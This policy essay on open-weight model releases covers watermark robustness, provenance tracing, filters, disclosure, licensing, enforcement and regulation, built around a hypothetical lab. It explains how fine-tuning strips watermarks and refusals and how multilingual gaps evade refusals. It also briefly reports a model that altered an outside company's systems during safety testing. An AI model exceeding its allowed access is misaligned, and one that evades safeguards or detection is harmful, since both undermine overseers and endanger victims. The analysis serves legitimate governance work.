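A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone check whether a particular model wrote a text. In a common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, an unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens. Finding 80 would be strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote it.

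A company that hosts its model can watermark the output by adding a preference for certain words as the model chooses each one. With open weights, the user controls that step and can leave it out. The developer therefore has to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, so that the preference for those words becomes part of the weights.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested how well such watermarks survive the changes people commonly make to models. They watermarked a model with 7 billion parameters, altered it in various ways and tried to detect the watermark in 200-token passages. These are the results for the method described above, with the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary text by mistake:

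| Change to the model | Watermarked passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% |

Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer would usually leave the watermark intact, but someone who fine-tunes the model may remove it by accident.

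Later methods have made some progress. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated merges during training, which raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 40%, measured with a stricter detector that flagged only 1% of ordinary text. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a watermark that strongly resists both edits to the text and attacks on the weights. Other researchers should try to break it, as they did with tamper-resistant training, before a releaser relies on it.

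Even a damaged watermark can give investigators a lead. Suppose the police have 1,000 scam letters, of which 100 came from a fine-tuned copy of Larkfield's model. At the table's 35% detection rate, they would correctly flag 35 of these and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. A flagged letter would then have a 44% chance of coming from the model, up from 10%. This is too weak for a conviction, and the watermark would not identify the writer because anyone can download the model. But it could help the police decide which letters to examine together, or help victims show which model a blackmailer had used.

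Larkfield would have to keep the detection key secret, since anyone misusing the model who had it could keep rewriting a letter until the detector missed it. Instead of sharing the key, it could check texts for investigators on request. De Gregorio argues that legal duties to watermark belong with the companies that run applications, because users can remove a watermark from an open model. That seems right, since an honest chatbot company can reliably add an ordinary watermark, but Larkfield cannot.

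### Tracing a model's descent

To identify a stripped copy of Larkfield's model uploaded under another name, a platform needs to recognise the model itself. Watermarks on text do not help with this. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative tends to stay much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model, and software can compare the derivative's weights with the parent's. A developer can also plant a mark, such as an odd reply to a secret phrase.

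UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprints at a crime scene, which people can avoid leaving with some effort but which investigators still find useful. A hospital could use the methods to check whether a model it had bought descended from one with a known flaw. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting platforms to adopt them. None of the methods can find a copy on a private computer unless the police seize the computer.

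### If misusers switch the tools off

UK AISI recommends supplying filters with the weights because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated misusers and give downstream developers safeguards to build into products. It accepts that a misuser can delete the filters.

The case for supplying a filter with the weights is strongest for honest deployers, who have no reason to switch it off. In OpenAI's tests, its filter applied a written policy more accurately than the ordinary gpt-oss models did, so a school that received only the model would be less well protected.

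The benefit against unskilled misusers is less certain. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate through a school's chatbot cannot remove its filter, because the school runs the chatbot. If he can install a model himself, he can probably install one whose filter somebody else has already removed. UK AISI's ratings of these measures are its researchers' best guesses, so a releaser should not claim that its filter will prevent a specific share of crimes.

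The tools also do not affect the blackmailer, which limits how much credit Larkfield can take for them. Larkfield still has a duty to test the model and report the flaw in the clinic software, even if it supplies these tools.

### How much to disclose

Detailed warnings can help attackers. If Larkfield wrote that its model could break into clinics' computer systems through a particular flaw in their record-keeping software, it would be giving them instructions. But clinics would not know they needed to update the software if Larkfield never disclosed the flaw.

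Larkfield can report the size of the danger without publishing the method. It can publish the number of practice networks that novices entered, give the details of the flaw only to the software's maker, and name the software once a patch is available. OpenAI similarly published its worst-case scores and a general account of its methods, withheld the dangerous copies of the model, and privately gave its outside reviewers further details about the training data.

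Some details help both deployers and misusers. If Larkfield reports that refusals fail more often in Yoruba, deployers can add a filter and misusers can switch languages. Larkfield should still publish this, because a misuser could discover it in an afternoon, while a clinic might never think to check. It should be more cautious about biology. Naming the step in making a virus that a model helps with most could save a terrorist months of work, and few deployers need to know it. Larkfield should publish the overall conclusion and give the details to government testers.

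Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot create public trust by itself. A releaser that withholds information should therefore state what kind it is, why it is dangerous and who has seen it. The risk of helping attackers would not justify omitting every score for dangerous abilities, as the Inkling card does, because a score does not reveal how to carry out an attack.

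### A clinic with one computer

Consider a clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, with eleven staff and one computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. It wants to use Larkfield's laptop version to summarise visits and draft messages to patients in English and Yoruba. None of the staff specialise in AI. The clinic chose an open model so it could keep its records on the premises.

Hardware is the first constraint. For comparison, even the compressed version of Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model can run on a 16-gigabyte card, according to TechInformed, but not alongside another model of the same size. The clinic could run the two in turn to check its drafts overnight, but this wouldn't work for live chat with patients. Larkfield would help more by supplying a small filter that runs on the computer's main processor.

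The clinic also needs test results for the version and languages it will use. OpenAI's card gives both. At the highest reasoning setting, the smaller gpt-oss model answered 81% of general knowledge questions correctly in Spanish, 61% in Swahili and 50% in Yoruba. It scored 43 out of 100 on realistic health conversations, compared with 58 for the larger model. Without web access, it got 91% of a set of short factual questions wrong. If Larkfield published only its main model's scores in English, the clinic could badly overestimate how well its version would perform.

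The clinic may not find its answer in published scores for filters either. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 53% on the same kind of questions in Yoruba, but OpenAI warns that this score measures the model's knowledge in conversation, not how well it applies a policy. Until somebody tests that, the clinic should have a Yoruba-speaking nurse approve every message.

Larkfield could make all this manageable with a two-page guide and a test program that needs no programming. The guide would tell the clinic to:

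1. run the supplied tests in English and Yoruba before changing anything
2. give the model the clinic's own drug list to consult, and never let it suggest a dose from memory
3. run the tests again after any fine-tuning, and go back to the original model if refusals have fallen sharply
4. keep a nurse or doctor responsible for everything that reaches a patient
5. report surprising failures to Larkfield, without including patient records

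If translating and checking the tests costs $3,000 per language, Larkfield could cover fifteen languages for $45,000, less than a sixth of the cost of its three-week wait for the clinic software patch. It cannot cover every language, so it should start with the languages it advertises and list the others as untested.

Suppose the clinic then finds that the model will explain in Yoruba how to forge a prescription, though it refuses in English. Larkfield cannot fix the clinic's copy remotely, but it can confirm the fault, add it to the model card, write a filter rule that catches such requests and tell the other deployers who have asked for updates.

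## Who can enforce anything after release

A clinic that finds a fault in its model has good reason to report it, but a blackmailer won't report his own misuse, so someone has to find him or act against one of the parties that helped the model reach him. The third disagreement about responsibility is over who can do this. If the police could reliably catch misusers and hold them to account, there would be much less need to ask anything of Larkfield. A duty of care would bind only the companies that chose to follow it if nobody could enforce it against releasers.

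### Catching the misuser

To punish the man who blackmailed the dental patients, the police have to identify him, arrest him and gather evidence that a court will accept. Open weights make identifying him harder, because someone who runs Larkfield's model at home leaves no payment details or request logs for investigators to demand. The police still have their usual leads, such as the ransom payment and the traces he left on the clinic's network.

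He may also live abroad, where the police have no interest in a crime against a foreign dental clinic. Even if that country's government cooperates, a request for evidence can take months to pass between ministries, and he can wipe his computer in the meantime.

Many states have too few investigators for crimes of this kind. In a 2025 Interpol survey, only 30% of African member countries had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 29% had a repository for digital evidence. Richer countries have both, but much online fraud there still goes unsolved.

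Suppose the blackmailer expects to make $50,000 and considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $500,000. Prison will deter him only if he thinks his chance of conviction is above 10%. If he thinks it is 1%, the sentence would have to be ten times worse to deter him, which no sensible legislature would try.

Arresting the person responsible may not help the patients much either. If he did $2 million of damage and owns little besides a used car, he couldn't pay for most of it even if a court ordered him to.

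### Downstream developers and licences

The stranger who stripped the model's refusals may be easier to find than the blackmailer, because he published the result under an account on a public site, but he may have broken no law. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that developers who modify a model can add abilities or compromise its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. European law largely does not cover him. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

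Some releasers try to control downstream developers through the licence. Google's Gemma licence, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), forbids certain uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the agreement. This control depends on every later developer repeating the terms, because fine-tuning carries over a model's abilities automatically but not its licence.

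In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers repeat a licence's use restrictions when they release derived models. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and checked which of their 133,812 descendants still showed any restriction.

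Visible restrictions faded with a half-life of 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification and re-upload. If every original model starts with its restrictions visible, the share that remains after *n* steps is roughly

2^(−n/1.31),

or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

In the same study, an outsider could tell from public records what restrictions applied to 38% of models one step from the original, but to only 9% of models seven steps away. Most of the rest had no usable licence information or had an ancestor with none. Developers were also slightly more likely to give a merged model a permissive licence when they combined restricted and unrestricted models (6.6%) than when all the parents were restricted (4.5%).

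Openness alone does not explain the loss. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Python software packages, whose developers list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form. Licences became less restrictive over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. The comparison is loose because it concerned rules about sharing code, not about harm, but it suggests that automatic records would preserve much more than voluntary ones.

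Developers are even less likely to keep a licence's restrictions when they build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of software repositories kept the obligations of AI-specific licences on the models they used, while *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) put the figure at 4.2%. Many popular models have no such restrictions. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the 500 leading open models use permissive licences, which are incompatible with limits on use.

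Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction may still apply in law after it disappears from the records, but the releaser may not be able to enforce it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* casts doubt on whether copyright protects weights, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, Larkfield might be able to sue only people who had accepted its licence, not someone who got the file from a friend.

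A licence clause would not deter a blackmailer, who is already committing a crime, even if it still applied to every modified version of the model. Such clauses mainly affect honest companies, which want to know what they may do with a model, and platforms, which can cite a breach when they remove a model. Larkfield should write its restrictions clearly for these companies and platforms, but it should not count the restrictions as a precaution against the blackmail.

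### What platforms and cloud companies can do

Hosting platforms are much easier to reach than misusers, because they have offices, lawyers and a business to protect. A platform can remove a stripped copy of Larkfield's model, suspend the account that posted it, and compare new uploads with the original to find further copies, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. If Hugging Face took two days to remove a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, at three million downloads a month, people would already have downloaded it about 200,000 times, including some repeats.

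MacCarthy is more hopeful about removal. He argues that anyone who wants a dangerous model has to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would no longer want it. He observes that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images without expecting perfect obedience, and that these bans still do good.

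MacCarthy's argument is strongest for the largest models, which few people can run without renting chips. It is weaker for Larkfield's laptop version, which people can copy to a memory stick, pass on and run offline. A cloud company also cannot easily tell which model a customer is running unless it inspects the customer's private work, which hospitals and banks would object to. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach servers and companies abroad, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

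Platforms could also repair the missing licence records. Xu and colleagues simulated several ways of doing this, including two in which the platform copied a missing licence from the model's ancestors. These two methods achieved nothing when applied to fewer than half of the models without a licence, and worked reliably only when applied to nearly all of them. In many model families, no ancestor has a stated licence, so the platform had nothing to copy.

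In the third, the platform ensured that every model it covered had a definite licence, and treated the model as restricted if there was no licence to inherit. When this rule covered three-quarters of the models without a licence, the distance at which most models became impossible to audit rose from 7 steps to about 20 on average, though individual simulations varied widely. A platform that wants to know where its models come from should therefore require uploaders to state it, rather than try to guess later.

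Companies that spread or use a model's output can sometimes act without knowing which model produced it. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required social networks and similar sites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on companies that provide access to models, which it says are often best placed to act. That is true only for people who use those companies' services.

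### European rules for releasers

Rules are easiest to enforce against Larkfield, because it has a registered office and a bank account and must make its most important decision before it loses control of the model. Its obligations depend on its size and location, so suppose it is an American company with customers in Europe, earns $150 million a year, and used 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its main model.

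The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Open-source models are exempt from some of its paperwork, including the technical documentation, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. A releaser that forbids certain uses may therefore lose the exemption.

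Larkfield's main model would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the exemption excludes models that pose a systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Larkfield would have to test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkfield could be fined up to €15 million. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, the order would have little effect beyond the company's own page and any platform that cooperated.

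The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must make safeguards robust against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and take account of how they will release the model. Refusal training alone would not meet that standard for open weights, so Larkfield would have to show that the risk was acceptable without it. The code's requirement to guard the weights against theft ends once the developer publishes them, so the decision to publish must receive all the scrutiny that the security rules no longer provide.

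Regulators enforce these rules to protect the public, but the rules do not compensate victims. The revised EU Product Liability Directive is more important for compensation. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover a release next month. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role when a case is too technical for the victim to prove. A third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

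The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a university group's research release would normally be exempt. Courts have not yet decided whether selling access to the same model, as Larkfield does, makes a free release commercial.

If Ruth lived in the EU, she could claim for her physical injury, but she would still have to show that the model was defective. The blackmailed patients could claim only for harm the directive covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm, and not for the money they paid. Larkfield could also blame the stranger who removed the refusals, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. But a claim against an anonymous hobbyist would be of very little use to Ruth.

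### American rules for releasers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer, but Larkfield is below both thresholds.

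New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced that ban with rules about publishing and reporting. Neither state's law lets victims sue under it, so even a very large releaser would owe the patients nothing under these statutes.

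The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a duty of care. It would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers that failed to take reasonable care in designing an AI system or warning about its dangers. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The White House, by contrast, has recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's misuse.

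The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review of new frontier models, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models are exempt and that the White House has no plans to publish the review's framework. MacCarthy points out that, oddly, the exemption could let a model skip review even though publishing its weights makes it harder to control. When Meta put its closed Muse Spark 1.1 through safety testing, the model altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could then skip the review.

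A mandatory review might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case they do.

### Chinese rules for releasers

China's approach matters because Chinese laboratories publish many of the leading open-weight models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the national standards committee TC260 issued in September 2026, lists two weaknesses of open models: people can remove or bypass their safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules.

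China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 assigns separate safety responsibilities to developers, service providers and users. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the Chinese state radio site 央广网, explains that companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. A company that releases open weights can do this only until it publishes them.

None of this is binding law. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when assessing a company. Chinese courts can still award damages. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim has to show more than harm. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous an AI system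 is, the higher the duty of care of its developers and providers compared with that of its users.

China has not decided how strictly to treat open releases. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that in July Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster argues that the government wants both and has not yet chosen a balance, although some observers took Xi's support for open source as settled policy.

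For Larkfield's planned release, the main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it requires of Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, and the Commission can fine | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, despite the open weights |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Nothing unless it signs, but signing helps to show compliance |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from 9 December | Compensation for injuries from defects, if the release is commercial |
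| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing, because Larkfield is too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January | Nothing, for the same reason |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing, unless it operates in China |

Most of these rules depend on a company's size or the cost of training, which are easy to check but only roughly related to danger. A laboratory like Larkfield, with two hundred employees, can release an open model as capable as any other and fall outside both American statutes. The European rule covers it, but the Commission might struggle to collect a fine if Larkfield had no assets or customers in Europe.

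### Where export controls reach

Export controls let a government require a licence to send sensitive items abroad. They work best on things that are hard to copy. The US rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some powerful closed models but exempted published ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights after publication, and the Commerce Department is not enforcing the control on closed weights either.

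When the government issued a licence order to Anthropic in June 2026, Anthropic could comply by switching off its hosted models. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. If Larkfield received such an order before release, it could keep its weights private, but after release it could not switch off the copies other people had downloaded.

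Just Security, an online law journal, argues that licensing open weights before publication would also destroy open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. It adds that licensing would do little about domestic misuse.

Governments can control chips more easily, because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this control to remote use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip limits by renting chips in third countries.

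Such a rule may delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but it will not affect someone running an existing one at home. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Another Just Security article concludes that controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open releases and their developers are spread across the world. That time may be enough for defenders. If a control delays a dangerous ability by six months and clinics use those months to install better software, it has done some good even though the ability still arrives.

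### Weak policing and care at the source

The police will miss many people who misuse released models, especially in states with few investigators. Prevention can partly substitute for this missing deterrence, so it seems that releasers should take more care.

The inference holds for some precautions more than others. Suppose there are two countries where criminals would use Larkfield's model against clinics, and that every attempt succeeds against an unpatched clinic and fails against a patched one.

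| | Strong policing | Weak policing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted break-ins a year | 100 | 400 |
| Clinics that install the patch | 75% | 30% |
| Break-ins prevented | 75 | 120 |

Waiting for the patch prevents more break-ins in the second country, even though fewer clinics install it. But if only 15% of clinics there installed it, the patch would prevent 60 break-ins, fewer than in the first country. A state that cannot afford investigators may well have clinics that cannot afford technicians, so the poverty that makes a precaution more necessary can also make it less effective. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data avoids this problem because it requires no action from anyone in the country where the model is used.

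Deterrence depends mostly on where the attacker lives, which may be far from the victim. A blackmailer in a country with few investigators can attack a clinic in Boston, so Larkfield cannot dismiss weak policing elsewhere as a local problem.

The inference also doesn't justify every precaution. Weak policing doesn't make tamper-resistant training work. It is also a poor reason to withhold an ordinary model, because people in poorer countries often have the most to gain from one. The clinic in Ibadan would lose a useful tool because its country's police were short of staff. Only a danger large enough to outweigh such losses, like the epidemic, could justify withholding a model.

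Weak enforcement after release strengthens the case for precautions that place a light burden on developers, provided they work without much help from the state or the victim, but it adds little to the case for precautions that place a heavy burden on them.

### Would duties push users to less careful releasers?

Limited enforcement is also an argument against a duty of care, because the duty binds only the releasers a court or regulator can reach. If it delays their models or makes them more expensive or less useful, people may switch to models from companies that take less care, and the public could end up worse off.

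Whether it does depends on how many switch and how much worse the alternative is. Let *a* be the harm per user without the duty, *b* the harm per user of a releaser that follows it, and *c* the harm per user of the less careful rival. The duty still reduces total harm as long as the share of users who switch is below

(a − b) / (c − b).

Suppose 100 schools using Larkfield's model would have 10 serious incidents a year without the duty and 4 with it, while 100 schools using the rival's model would have 16. The duty then reduces incidents as long as fewer than half the schools (6/12) switch to the rival. If a fifth switched, there would be 6.4 incidents per 100 schools. If 70% switched, there would be 12.4, more than without the duty.

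This calculation applies to honest users. Misusers will look for the most useful model without safeguards whatever the law requires, and some will switch to another model if Larkfield delays its release. Switching to a weaker model would be an improvement, because on the earlier figures for practice networks it would let them into 31 clinics out of a hundred instead of 36.

Displacement also affects some precautions more than others. A patch stays in place when users switch to another model. A testing programme costs money but need not make the model less attractive. Overcautious refusals do make it less attractive, because a hospital security team that keeps getting them has a good reason to download something else. The displacement objection would therefore apply much more strongly to a duty that mainly required refusals than to one that required testing and warnings.

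The objection also holds only if the developers of substitute models are less careful, and the evidence on that is mixed. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian article about Chinese AI, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. The figure is second-hand, and a company may have assessed a model without publishing the result. But some leading Chinese laboratories have become more cautious. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks.

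DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will now approve hosted access and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for its own service may still not qualify for download. It will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. The company could change this policy, and nobody has yet seen how it handles a difficult case. Even so, the policy makes it hard to assume that users who leave an American releaser will always find a less careful one, particularly when the American government exempts American open-weight developers from review.

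Governments can also impose a duty on foreign releasers by making it a condition of market access. The EU AI Act already does this in principle, and MacCarthy recommends that the United States do the same for all models, open and closed. This would give a reason to comply to a foreign company that wants to sell services to American hospitals, but not to a group that only gives weights away and doesn't want customers.

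### Evidence that would decide between them

The two inferences lead to different predictions. If care by releasers works, harm should fall after they adopt a precaution, and should fall more where the police are weak, if the precaution reaches the victims there. If duties mainly push users elsewhere, downloads should shift to releasers the duty doesn't cover, and total harm should stay the same or rise.

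European enforcement starts in August 2026, and New York's law starts in January 2027. Around each date, researchers could compare downloads of similar models from releasers the rule covers and releasers it doesn't. Simply counting downloads before and after would be misleading, because a better model comes out every few weeks and attracts users for reasons unrelated to law. The most informative cases would be releases that a company delayed or changed specifically to comply, while a comparable model stayed available elsewhere.

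Download counts alone cannot show harm. Whenever police forces and insurers recovered a criminal's computer, they would need to record which model he had used and compare its weights with known models to see whether its safeguards had been removed and who had released the original. The displacement objection would be much stronger if most of these stripped copies came from releasers that no duty could reach. If most instead came from models whose releasers had skipped a test they could easily have run, there would be a very strong case for enforcing a duty against those releasers.

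Evidence about patches would be the easiest to gather, because patches work whether or not anyone is traced. Larkfield could ask the clinic software's maker how many clinics in each country had installed the update by the release date, then compare that with the break-ins those clinics reported over the following year.

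## What credible release guidance contains

Larkfield hopes to publish its weights next month, but researchers may need years to learn whether duties on releasers reduce harm. Some people would tell Larkfield to wait. *Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, a think tank, makes the fullest case for keeping weights private until a laboratory has shown that it can release them safely. Objections to that case help explain what a good release policy needs.

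### Waiting for evidence

If a laboratory withholds a harmless model, the public loses some months of benefits, but the laboratory can still release it later. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model, which will be on thousands of computers by the time there is clear evidence of harm. On this view, the laboratory should therefore have to justify releasing the weights but not keeping them private. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that future releases will be safe, because models keep improving and few developers test consistently for dangerous abilities.

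Most existing models could stay open under the think tank's proposal. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but would still help science, its developer could let verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health records. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some future models might never qualify for open release.

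Tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule out all of them, so requiring literal proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban on releasing weights. Thinking Machines' more workable rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Vetted defenders might get access first, to patch their systems and fine-tune the model into detection tools. Vetted researchers could study how it fails, and monitored public access would show what people try to do with it. The company doesn't assume that every model's weights will eventually be published, but it says a model held back today may become less risky once likely victims have better defences.

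Waiting has a cost even when it ends in a release. Defenders learn by working with capable models, so stages that move too slowly leave them preparing for last year's attacks. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether it could change the decision. Suppose Larkfield's release is worth $100 million to the public and a two-month delay would cost $5 million of that. If there is a 3% chance that the two months would reveal a danger that would do $1 billion of damage, the delay saves on average

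0.03 × ($1,000 million − $100 million) = $27 million,

which easily justifies it. If nobody runs any tests or patches anything during those two months, the chance of learning something is close to zero, and Larkfield has thrown away $5 million. A laboratory that delays should therefore know what it is trying to find out and when it will decide.

A harder problem is that each laboratory judges its own evidence. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, uses gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI delayed that release for more testing, then decided for itself that it could go ahead. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The article slightly overstates the lack of outside oversight, since OpenAI had consulted outside reviewers, but none of them could have stopped the release. If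 every laboratory decides for itself how long to wait, the least cautious one publishes first. This is a good reason to adopt shared standards and use outside testers, but it does little to justify the other laboratories releasing models without waiting.

The least cautious laboratory may also be in another country. The assumption that Chinese developers will publish whatever American ones hold back was reasonable in 2025 but is less certain now. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 policy analysts were warning that China might soon change its approach to open weights. A month later, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Foreign substitutes still limit how long a delay is useful, so Larkfield should base the length of any delay on what defenders can finish before a comparable model arrives.

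### Seven tests for a release policy

A release policy is credible if outsiders can use it to predict what the laboratory will do and to check afterwards whether it did. Seven features make that possible.

The laboratory should say in advance which finding would stop or delay the release. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a model and promised customers a date can explain away almost any result. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, shows how specific such a commitment can be. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it until it has faced harder tests. For example, a single complete break-in to a realistic company network, without setting off any alarms, would confirm the rating.

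Release guidance should also assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. If a model is scored while it still refuses requests, a clinic can learn very little from that score about the copy a blackmailer will use.

A claim that a release adds little risk cannot be assessed until the laboratory names the baseline. The laboratory should compare the release with both the best existing open model and a fixed baseline, so that small increases in risk across successive releases remain visible as they add up. Meta's threat scenarios use a fixed baseline, a world without frontier AI, to judge whether an attack has become much cheaper or faster.

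Outside testers matter because the laboratory's staff want to release the model and may lack the knowledge to judge their own results, since information about biological weapons is scarce and closely guarded. Outside testers can also have a stake in the result. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between the heads of Nvidia, whose chips run open models, and Anthropic, which sells closed ones. A laboratory should choose at least one tester with nothing to gain from either result and let that tester publish any disagreement.

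Good guidance says who should do each task. If a policy only asks "the ecosystem" to watch for misuse, each party can assume that another is doing it. Srikumar and colleagues, writing for Partnership on AI in 2024, avoided this by assigning each of 15 measures to one or more kinds of organisation. For example, they assigned hosting platforms and application developers the task of penalising people who break the rules. They also noted that platforms can enforce their rules more effectively against people who upload models, who need an account, than against people who download them.

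The laboratory needs a plan for harm that it discovers after release, when it can no longer recall the model. Somebody has to know in advance which software makers, platforms and officials to call, because finding the right contacts after an attack will waste days.

Finally, the laboratory should admit what it does not know. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists seven difficulties, including that testers cannot fully imitate an attacker without doing something dangerous or unethical, and that success on a simple test may not carry over to a realistic one. Readers can use such admissions to help decide how large a safety margin to demand.

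### How the main documents compare

Two of the documents are now mainly of historical interest. Srikumar and colleagues recommended that developers start with restricted access if a model could learn by itself beyond the abilities of AI at the time, or could act directly in the world, for instance by executing commands online. That described a few unusual systems in 2024 but would cover most leading open models today, including Larkfield's.

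NIST published its document, a second draft of voluntary guidelines, in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts, partly to make the guidelines more useful to developers of open models. NIST wrote the draft partly under an executive order that President Trump rescinded the same month. Comments closed in March 2025, and NIST appears never to have issued a final version. The latest step listed in the online policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, under *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is the processing of those comments.

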